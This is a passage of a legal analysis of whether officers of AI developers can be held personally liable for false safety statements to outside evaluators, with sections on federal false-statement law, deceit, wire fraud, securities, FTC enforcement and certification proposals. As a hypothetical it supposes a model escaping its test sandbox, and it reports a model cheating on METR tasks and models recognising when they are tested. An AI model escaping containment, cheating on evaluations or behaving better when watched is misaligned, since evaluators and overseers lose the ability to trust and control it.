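The AI laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 mostly penalise the developer rather than its officers for a false safety statement. Older American laws against lying apply to individuals in any industry, but each protects a particular kind of victim, such as a government agency, an investor or a consumer. An officer who deceives an evaluator could therefore go to prison or face no consequences, depending on who received the false statement and what they did with it.

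Suppose again that the head of safety signs the hypothetical letter knowing that statement (b) is false. She has left a model's recent escape from its test environment off the list of incidents.

### A letter to a government evaluator

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal body. The statement need not be made under oath, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed it or lost money. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. Section 1001 is the most obvious charge if the head of safety sends her letter to CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

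A statement is material if it could influence a decision of the body that receives it. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Gaudin (1995) that the jury must decide whether a statement is material. CAISI cannot block the release of a model, so the officer's lawyers would ask which decision the lie could have influenced. Prosecutors could reply that CAISI decides what to test next and whether to warn other agencies, and that news of an escape could affect both decisions.

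Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "wilfully" in section 1001 means that the defendant knew it was unlawful to lie. Many federal forms carry a warning about section 1001 near the signature, which makes that knowledge easy to prove. A letter sent under a testing agreement may carry no warning, and the head of safety could say that she considered it informal correspondence between researchers. Jurors might still doubt that a senior executive believed she could lawfully lie to a government office.

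CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but that would probably not protect her. In United States v. Rodgers (1984), a man voluntarily called the FBI and falsely reported that his wife had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because both agencies had authority to investigate such reports, even though neither could issue a binding decision. The Court excluded only matters peripheral to an agency's business, and testing AI models is central to CAISI's. No court seems to have ruled on a statement made under one of these agreements.

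Whether the disclosure was voluntary matters more if she only leaves something out. Section 1001 also prohibits concealing a material fact, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it. David Safavian, a federal official, asked his agency's ethics office whether he could go on a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, and did not mention Abramoff's interest in the agency's property. An appeals court in Washington threw out his concealment convictions in 2008 because no law required him to tell the ethics office everything once he had chosen to consult it. By the same reasoning, a developer with no duty to report incidents to CAISI could send it an incomplete list without committing this form of the crime. Statement (b) is riskier for the head of safety because it asserts that the list is complete.

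She might try to mislead CAISI with a true statement, such as "we have given you our incident log", knowing that staff never entered the escape in it. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law, which prohibits false statements made to influence banks and their federal insurer, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Defendants can argue that section 1001 has the same limit, although it also prohibits "fraudulent" statements, a word that the law in *Thompson* lacks.

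Section 1001 does not cover lies to the UK's institute, since it protects only the US government. It might cover a lie that reaches CAISI through someone else, because federal law punishes people who wilfully cause others to commit an offence, as the Uber case showed. If the head of safety gives METR a false answer because she knows METR will pass it on to CAISI, prosecutors could argue that she used METR as an innocent messenger.

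### A letter to a private evaluator

METR and Apollo Research are private bodies, so a lie told only to them is mainly a matter for the civil courts. The traditional claim is fraudulent misrepresentation, also called deceit. The claimant must prove that the defendant made a false representation with a guilty state of mind, intending the claimant to rely on it, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. An officer who commits deceit is personally liable even if she acted for her employer's benefit.

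A statement can be deceit even if the speaker doesn't know it is false. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a representation as fraudulent if the speaker lacks the confidence she expresses or knows that she lacks the basis she implies. Suppose the head of safety writes that the evaluator has received the model the company will release, but she never asked the training team which model that was. Her statement is false, and although she doesn't know that, a court could treat it as fraud because she knows she has no basis for it.

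METR's practice of publishing the assurances it has assumed to be true would help to prove reliance. The person who lied can't normally use METR's failure to verify them as a defence, since victims of deliberate fraud have no general duty to investigate. But a claimant can't justifiably rely on a statement that is obviously false. An evaluator with company laptops and access to the incident records might have to explain why it believed a list that those records contradicted.

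Proving loss is a bigger obstacle. METR takes no payment for evaluations, so it would not lose a fee. If its staff spent two months testing the wrong model, it could try to recover their salaries and other wasted costs, which might come to a few hundred thousand dollars. It could also have a contract claim, but usually only against the company, because an officer who signs for a company is not normally a party to the contract.

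Other people who relied on the letter might have larger losses. Under the *Restatement*, someone who lies is also liable to people she had reason to expect would act on the statement in a similar transaction. A bank that bought the model after reading her assurance in METR's report might qualify. A claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness, usually protects a smaller group. It covers false information supplied for other people's business decisions, and courts could disagree about whether free safety research qualifies.

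A different rule applies when someone suffers physical harm. In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), several California school districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student there accused him of molesting her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the districts for misrepresentation, even though she had never seen the references, because the districts could foresee that a false reference might lead a school to hire a dangerous man. The decision covers both negligent and intentional misrepresentations that create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

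Victims of an AI accident could compare a false safety letter to those references, but they would have to show that the evaluator's reliance on the letter led to their injury. The school in *Randi W.* could have refused to hire the administrator, whereas METR cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. If the developer would have released it whatever METR wrote, the lie did not cause the harm. The victims' argument would be stronger if the developer had promised to wait for a favourable assessment.

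### When the aim is money

Federal prosecutors often charge corporate lies as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The crime requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception and the use of an electronic communication between states or countries. An emailed letter can easily meet the communication requirement, but many lies are not wire fraud because the people who told them weren't trying to obtain money or property.

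Louis Ciminelli ran a construction company in Buffalo, New York, that won a $750 million development project after he and others secretly tailored the bidding requirements to suit it. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the awarding body of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. In Ciminelli v. United States (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory because such information is not a traditional form of property.

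A deceived evaluator similarly loses information it needed to reach a sound conclusion. If the head of safety hides the escape only to get a favourable report or avoid embarrassment, she has probably not committed wire fraud. Prosecutors might reply that she obtained the evaluators' labour for nothing. But in Kelly v. United States (2020), which concerned officials who closed traffic lanes near a New Jersey bridge out of political spite, the Supreme Court held that employees' time counts only if obtaining it was an aim of the scheme.

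The position changes if the officer lied to obtain someone's money. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), a painting contractor won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed paperwork along. The contractor did the painting well and argued that the state had therefore lost nothing. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, ruling that using a material lie to obtain money is enough for wire fraud, even if the victim suffers no net financial loss.

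Suppose a bank has agreed to pay the developer $50 million for access to the model if METR reports no serious incidents. The head of safety hides the escape from METR so that the bank will pay. After *Kousisis*, she could not defend herself by proving that the model was worth $50 million. She could still argue that she deceived METR rather than the bank, because appeals courts have disagreed about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses property. That argument would be weak if METR passed her assurance on to the bank.

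### Investors who read the report

An evaluator's published report can also turn a private assurance into a statement to investors. The 2024 SolarWinds ruling allowed a fraud claim to proceed over a web page written for customers, because investors could read it too. If METR's report quotes the head of safety's assurance that the company has disclosed every incident, and the share price falls when the escape comes to light, investors could sue her under Rule 10b-5, though they would have to prove scienter and the rule's other elements.

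Investors would also have to connect the officer with the published words. Under *Janus* (2011), private plaintiffs can sue over a false statement only if the defendant had ultimate authority over it, and METR controls its own reports. But a quotation attributed to her by name is good evidence that she made the statement. If METR summarises what "the company" said, investors could rely on *Lorenzo* (2019) and argue that she joined a fraudulent scheme by knowingly supplying the lie for publication. They would need evidence that she expected it to reach investors. A lie in a private letter that METR had agreed to keep secret would not usually be enough.

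Since 2026 these claims have mattered to more developers. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for many years, but SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement. Section 11 applies to that statement, so to avoid liability for any false passage, the chief executive and other signatories would have to prove that they had investigated it.

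Anthropic makes limited promises in that document about the safety of its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company describes release decisions as judgement calls and says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". An investor who lost money because a safeguard failed would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised adequate safeguards in the document.

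A warning does not protect the signatories if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. By analogy, a developer's prospectus could mislead if it warned that a model might escape its test environment when the signatories knew that one already had.

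A prospectus could also misdescribe the evaluators. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not other companies accept them. If a prospectus claimed that evaluators had unrestricted access while the company was hiding records from them, investors could sue the signatories under section 11. An evaluator that agreed to be named as the author of a report used in the prospectus could also be liable as an expert. Officers normally have an easier defence for passages that experts vouch for, but it would not help an officer who had deceived the expert.

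Damages under section 11 are roughly the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth at the time of the suit. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an offering price of $83 and a total of about 980 million shares. If a false passage later caused the share price to drop to $60, investors could claim $23 per share, or about $22.5 billion across all the shares, and an executive's insurance would cover at most a small part of that.

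In Slack Technologies v. Pirani (2023), the Supreme Court held that only people who can trace their shares to a misleading registration statement can sue under section 11. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at $83 in the offering can do this. But Anthropic let its non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal, so someone who bought on the Nasdaq that afternoon may not be able to show whether the shares came from the offering or from an employee.

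Section 11 also does not cover what officers say outside the registration statement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* published a message in which Dario Amodei promised, on the day of the listing, that Anthropic would train and release new models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety. Investors who believed that he had broken this promise would have to use Rule 10b-5 and show that he never meant to keep it, because a sincere promise does not become a lie when the speaker later changes his mind.

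OpenAI's officers do not yet face liability under section 11, which applies only once a registration statement takes effect. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported a preliminary filing in June, and Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has signalled a listing in 2027. Rule 10b-5 already protects OpenAI's private investors, as the SEC's case against Albert Saniger of Nate illustrates.

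### Consumers and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company believed it. A letter that only METR reads does not mislead consumers. But if the company expects METR to publish the assurance, the FTC could argue that the company has supplied the means of deceiving the public. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1922 against Winsted Hosiery, which labelled mostly cotton underwear as wool and so misled shoppers, though not the shops it sold to.

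In FTC v. Amy Travel Service (1989), an appeals court in Chicago set out the two-part test that courts use to hold individuals liable for a company's deception. The FTC can get an injunction against an officer who took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make her pay as well, it must show that she knew about the false claims, was recklessly indifferent to their truth, or suspected that they were probably false and avoided finding out. It need not prove that she meant to defraud anyone.

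This test covers a chief executive who let her head of safety make a claim she had reason to doubt. The financial threat weakened when the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that the FTC can't get refunds for consumers through its usual kind of court case. To get them, it must generally use a slower procedure or show that the defendant broke a specific rule or an earlier order.

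An order can still bind an executive at later companies. In 2022 the FTC brought a case against the alcohol-delivery app Drizly and its chief executive, James Rellas, over a breach that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The FTC alleged that Drizly had claimed to protect customers' information while failing to fix weaknesses it had known about for two years. The settlement requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future business of sufficient size that he runs. A similar order could make an AI executive responsible for evaluators' access at her next company.

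The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and concerns possible deception and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who says the FTC also plans to seek testimony from the two companies' top executives.

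An FTC investigation also makes it legally riskier to lie to a private evaluator. If an AI executive hid an incident from METR so that the FTC would not learn of it, prosecutors could argue that she was obstructing the FTC's investigation, the crime for which a jury convicted Uber's Joe Sullivan.

### Duties to the developer's own shareholders

An officer who lies to an evaluator may also breach her duties to her own company. Since 1996, Delaware courts have required directors to try in good faith to set up systems that alert them to serious problems, and to act on warning signs. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe the same duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected the argument that only directors have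 this duty and refused to dismiss the claim.

Laster limited most officers' duty to their own areas of responsibility. A head of human resources doesn't have to look for accounting fraud, though he might have to report it if the signs were bad enough. The head of safety at an AI developer would be responsible for the company's systems for recording incidents and assessing models. The Delaware Supreme Court said in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) that boards must make a particular effort to monitor risks central to the business. That case concerned an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Catastrophic risk from a frontier model is probably central to its developer's business in the same way.

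Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is harder than proving carelessness. An officer who sets up a flawed reporting system is not liable merely because it missed something. She could be liable if she knowingly failed to set up any system, or if she knew of an escape and did nothing. A deliberate lie is an easier case, because Delaware law treats an officer who knowingly makes a company break the law as disloyal, even if she does it to increase profits. If the lie to METR also violated California's SB 53, the head of safety might have to compensate the company for the resulting fine and other losses.

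Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, but they must first ask the board to sue or show that most directors could not judge the request impartially. The Tech Portal reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, together hold 50.1% of the votes, while a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. A shareholder who wanted to sue without asking the board would need to show why the directors chosen by the trust could not be impartial towards a founder. Delaware also amended its law in 2025 so that shareholders who inspect company records before suing mostly see formal board documents, which would usually not include an engineer's message to the head of safety.

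### When an opinion misleads

Statement (c), that the safeguards reduce the model's risk to an acceptable level, is an opinion. The leading case on misleading opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and two pension funds sued under section 11.

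Justice Elena Kagan rejected the funds' argument that an opinion is false whenever it turns out to be wrong. She explained that an opinion can lead to liability in three ways:

1. The speaker does not hold it. A chief executive who says she believes a contract is lawful, but thinks it is illegal, has misstated her own belief.
2. It contains a false fact. Kagan's example was a company that believes its televisions have the highest resolution available because it uses a patented technology that competitors lack. If they have the same technology, that part is false.
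3. It leaves out facts about how the speaker formed it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would probably expect the company to have consulted a lawyer.

The omitted fact must be serious. Kagan wrote that investors know companies weigh competing evidence, so an opinion doesn't mislead merely because one junior lawyer disagreed. The opinion might mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew the government took the opposite view.

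In Tongue v. Sanofi (2016), the Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5. A drug company had expressed optimism that regulators would approve its multiple sclerosis treatment, without disclosing that the regulators had repeatedly questioned the design of its trials. The court rejected the claim because the company's statements did not conflict with the criticism, and sophisticated investors would expect such a dialogue with regulators. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it did not disclose an evaluator's doubts about a test.

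*Omnicare* was about statements to investors, but Kagan drew on the common law of misrepresentation. The *Restatement* also says that an opinion can imply that the speaker knows of no facts that contradict it, so a private evaluator could use similar reasoning in a claim for deceit.

An opinion about safety can depend heavily on an unstated choice, such as how to score test attempts in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated when METR evaluated it in June 2026. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, and tasks that take more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

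A developer's prospectus might say, "We believe that our model cannot reliably complete projects longer than two working days." The officers who signed it might sincerely believe this because they think cheating should count as failure. But the larger estimate is about 24 times the smaller one, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know that the conclusion depended on how cheating was counted. Leaving that out could therefore make the opinion misleading. The same sentence in a letter to METR would be much less likely to mislead, because METR produced both estimates.

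A related problem is that a model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and worse afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell test conversations from real-world ones in a set of 1,000. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems.

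Statement (c) would not be misleading just because the head of safety knew about such research in general, since evaluators know about it too. Her position would be worse if her own team had found that the model followed safety rules in 99% of recognisable tests but only 80% of disguised ones. If she gave the evaluator only the 99% figure to support her opinion, she would be withholding a fact that directly contradicted the impression she gave, and it would not matter that the figure was accurate.

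### The letter under three states of mind

The table below applies these rules to each statement in the letter, assuming the statement is material and either false or misleading. "CAISI" means the letter goes to the government, and "published" means it reaches investors with her knowledge. Deceit also requires that someone relied on the statement and lost money.

| Statement | She knew it was false | She ignored a warning | She never asked |
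|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model we have supplied is the one we will release | Crime if sent to CAISI; deceit; Rule 10b-5 if published; wire fraud if she was after money | Probably deceit, and Rule 10b-5 if published; a crime only if she deliberately avoided the truth | Possibly deceit, because she implied that she had checked; otherwise negligence |
| (b) We have disclosed all incidents known to the company | Same as for (a), with the strongest evidence if she removed an incident from the list | Same as for (a); possible breach of her duty of oversight | Possibly deceit; breach of oversight only if she consciously had no system for collecting incidents |
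| (c) Our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Same as for (a), but only if prosecutors or claimants can prove she did not believe it or knew a supporting fact was false | Possibly deceit or a Rule 10b-5 claim, if the warning seriously undermined her opinion | Possibly misleading, because a safety opinion from someone in her post implies an inquiry |

If the head of safety honestly expected to release the model she had supplied, statement (a) was not a lie when she signed it, even if engineers changed the model a week later. But a person who learns that their earlier statement is no longer true may have to correct it while someone is still relying on it in a business transaction. She would be safer if she told the evaluator about the change before it published its report.

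The middle column depends on the warning. For (b), an engineer might write, "I think the model got out of the sandbox on Tuesday. It's not on the list." If the head of safety reads this and signs anyway, a civil court could easily find her reckless. Prosecutors would need to prove more than recklessness, because section 1001 requires knowledge. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the Supreme Court defined it in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011) as believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Telling the engineer not to investigate until the letter had gone out might qualify, but forgetting to reply would not.

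Criminal law helps the officer most in the last column, but she always knows whether she asked the security team. If she writes "I have confirmed with our security team that the list is complete" and never spoke to them, she has knowingly lied about her own work, whether or not the list is complete. Officers who certify internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have the same problem. She could reduce the risk by writing "I have not checked this with the security team", although an evaluator might then give the statement little weight.

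If she had signed a registration statement containing the same statements, section 11 would put her at risk of liability in all three columns for facts such as (a) and (b), because she would have to prove that she had made a reasonable investigation. A head of safety does not normally sign a registration statement, so this burden would usually fall on the chief executive and the directors, who know less about the tests.

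### Cases against AI executives so far

As of December 2026, no prosecutor, regulator or private claimant appears to have charged or sued an officer of an AI developer over a statement to an outside evaluator. The closest case is the civil suit that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over what they told the public about ChatGPT. Tech Times' *Florida OpenAI Lawsuit Names Sam Altman Personally in First State Case* (2026) reports that no American government had previously tried to hold an AI company's chief executive personally liable for harm to users.

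The suit has ten counts. International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company and Altman ignored warnings from inside and outside experts and falsely assured users the product was safe.

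Florida tries to tie Altman to those assurances through what he knew and did. LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* reports the state's allegations that OpenAI's own documents had warned since at least 2023 that its model could coach people to commit crimes, and that Altman overruled his safety staff. If the state can prove this, it will have evidence of a specific warning, which mattered so much in *Sundstrand*. It must still connect the warning to a particular false claim. One of its examples is a web page saying that OpenAI built ChatGPT "with safety in mind", which a court might find as vague as the SolarWinds press releases. OpenAI says that it designs its systems with safety in mind and has strengthened their safeguards.

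Uthmeier's office has also been considering criminal charges in a separate investigation, which began after a shooting at Florida State University. In September he asked the civil court for an order restricting OpenAI's development work, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

Other claimants have concentrated on companies. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names no executive. In November, nonprofit groups sued several developers, accusing them of knowingly building technology that could cause a catastrophe. The defendants listed in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) are companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A company can pay far more than its head of safety, and a claimant can often win against the company without proving what any one person knew.

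## Proposals for AI executives to certify safety claims, and the objections

Most of the laws, bills and lawsuits of 2026 do not target individual officers. Several proposals would change this by requiring executives to certify their companies' safety claims, or by holding them personally responsible for what their companies release.

### Who would sign, and for what

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released an outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. AI companies would need a charter to operate, much as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would sign certifications of safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to its board.

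Under general federal law, perjury means wilfully swearing to a material statement that one does not believe, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. An executive who carelessly signed a false certificate would not be guilty of perjury if they believed it was true. The early version of California's SB 1047 was stricter, because it could also have applied to an officer who certified compliance without checking.

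Jayapal's perjury clause might add little to existing law. Companies would presumably send the certificates to the new federal authority that oversees compliance, and lying to a federal body is already a crime under section 1001, with the same five-year maximum sentence. The signature would still help prosecutors by showing who made the statement. An officer who signed below a perjury warning could also hardly claim that she thought lying was lawful.

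The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI companies now report on their own capabilities and safety tests with no independent check and no personal liability for misrepresentation. It compares this to the conditions that led to the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. It proposes adapting four parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. The proposal would also stop companies from treating an AI system as a legal person in order to shift blame onto it.

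The effect of a safety certificate would depend on which of two models in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it followed. Under section 906, an officer commits a crime only if she knows that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements. Section 302 also requires her to describe her own work on the company's internal controls, and she would know if that description were false.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI*, Tsetis (2026), who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, calls for a broader duty. He recalls that his legal responsibility for the safety of his products kept him awake at night, and says this was good. Supplements fall under the same food and drug law under which the supermarket executive John Park was convicted. Tsetis wants consequences for AI leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide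 problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He would gain if personal liability made the public trust them and lose if it slowed them down, so his investments don't clearly bias him in either direction. His main evidence is his experience running one company in a different industry.

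In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a milder version in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its frontier AI framework. The developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements in its reports on how far it has automated its own research. ARI proposed no penalty for the officer, but federal examiners would test the models and inspect the company, so an officer who knowingly lied to them could face prosecution under section 1001.

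| Proposal | Who would be responsible | For what | Fault required | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter outline | Executives who sign | Quarterly certificates of safety and compliance | Wilfully signing something they don't believe, if ordinary perjury law applies | Up to five years in prison under that law |
| *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* | Whoever makes the personal certification | Claims about capabilities and safety | Knowledge, if it follows section 906 | Fines and prison, if it follows section 906 |
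| Tsetis | Leaders of AI companies | Known risks, neglected safety teams and hidden problems; no certificate | Knowledge for releasing a risky system; less clear for underfunding | Civil or criminal |
| ARI | A named officer, for the framework; the developer, for its reports | Maintaining the framework; reports on automated research | Knowledge, for false statements | Penalties for the developer only |

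Other proposals would punish AI companies or their leaders for what they do, regardless of what they claim. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy said it would force the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

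The economist Dean Baker thinks existing criminal law is enough if prosecutors are willing to use it. But in *On the Money* (2026), he doubts that the Justice Department under President Trump would act against AI companies in the public interest. A new certification law would have the same weakness if only federal officials could enforce it.

### What a signature could add

A certificate would establish who made a safety claim. When METR publishes a developer's assurances, it often attributes them to the company, and several people may have written them. Under *Janus* (2011), an officer can argue that she did not make a statement if someone else had final authority over it. That argument is much weaker if she signed a certificate that begins "I certify".

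Signing would also give an executive a reason to find out what her staff know. Tsetis writes that personal exposure made him want to hear about problems early, before anyone below him could play them down. In a large company, this usually means sub-certification, in which managers certify information about their own areas, but the results don't always reach the people who need them. In a survey of companies subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) found that 38% gave their disclosure committee, which decides what to tell investors, a formal summary or detailed compilation of the answers. Another 44% treated sub-certification as a separate process. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its security team reported an escaped model on a form that nobody compared with the list going to the evaluator.

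The research on audit partners and honesty pledges offers only weak evidence that signing in itself makes people more honest. A better argument for certification is that it could carry penalties for executives whom company fines barely affect.

A developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion takes in about $124,000 a minute. The largest fine for one false statement under California's SB 53 is $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $100,000, or less than a minute of revenue. A fine of $1 million that accrues daily for a year, as the FRONTIER Act might allow, comes to $365 million, which is a serious sum but still only about two days of revenue.

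A $1 million fine would matter much more to a head of safety who earns $1 million a year than to a founder with shares worth billions, who might fear only prison or a ban from running the company. Lawmakers would therefore need a different penalty to deter founders than to deter their employees.

### Why a personal fine may cost the officer little

Even a large personal fine may cost the officer very little. Delaware law lets a company pay an officer's legal costs, fines and settlements if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. An officer who knowingly lied should fail these tests. But most civil cases end in a settlement, often without any finding about what she knew, and the company may then decide that she met them.

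The company can also pay an executive's lawyers while the case continues, if she promises to repay the money if she is found not to qualify for indemnification. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance can cover what the company can't, and a settlement can preserve that coverage by avoiding a final ruling of fraud.

Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Officers are more exposed because they run the company and make most of its statements, but they have the same kinds of protection.

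Lawmakers can close some of these gaps. British rules bar financial firms from paying or insuring their managers' regulatory fines, and American law bars companies from indemnifying officers who have to repay bonuses under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC often requires settling defendants to promise not to seek reimbursement for their penalties. These restrictions are hard to enforce completely, because a company could compensate the officer with a larger bonus the following year.

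The officer will also face no penalty if nobody discovers the lie. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. They studied companies that had to replace Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, when it collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and the estimate is based on the extra fraud that came to light. The share could be lower for false AI safety claims, because they don't leave cash missing from a company's accounts.

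A simple formula combines these effects:

expected cost to the officer = fine × chance of discovery × chance of proof × share she pays herself

Suppose a head of safety faces a $1 million fine for hiding an incident. The chance of discovery is one in three, and the chance that the authorities could then prove she knew is one in two. Her company or its insurer would pay 80% of the fine. Her expected cost is about $33,000. If launching the model on time would raise the value of her shares by $500,000, the fine gives her little reason to tell the truth.

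Banning reimbursement would raise her expected cost to about $167,000. If evaluators also had enough access to double the chance of discovery, her expected cost would be about $333,000. It would exceed her gain only if a signed certificate and good records also raised the chance of proof above 75%. At a 90% chance of proof, it would be $600,000.

These numbers are invented, and real officers don't calculate like this. They may also care about their reputation, fear a trial or dislike lying. But the formula shows why a personal penalty works poorly by itself. Doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the fine, and it also gives the evaluator a more accurate picture of the model.

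### Ignorance and uncertainty

A knowledge standard can reward officers for not asking about safety problems. If the head of safety is liable only for statements she knows to be false, her lawyer may advise her not to read the incident log. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in the Japanese nuclear industry. It cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though operators followed formal compliance procedures.

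Certification can reduce this problem if the officer has to describe her inquiries as well as her conclusions. Large American factories already do something similar under the Clean Air Act. A senior official certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the company's reports are true, accurate and complete. A head of safety who signed such a statement without asking anyone would know it was false.

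Fukushima also suggests a limit to this reply. An officer can send every manager a questionnaire, receive uninformative answers and truthfully certify that she inquired. The evaluator would need to see her questions, and would still need other ways to learn what the managers left out.

Another objection is that AI safety is too unsettled for anyone to certify. Accountants have detailed rules about when a sale counts as revenue, but AI researchers still disagree about how to score a test in which the model cheated. They also struggle to explain models' behaviour. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," Nat Purser told AP. She works for a research institute that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers.

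The lack of a settled science of AI safety is a good argument against making an officer certify that a model is safe. Nobody could honestly give that guarantee, and an officer who had to sign it might come to treat the certificate as a formality. But it's a much weaker argument against certifying which model the evaluator received or whether the company has left a known incident off its list, because a developer can answer those questions without settled science.

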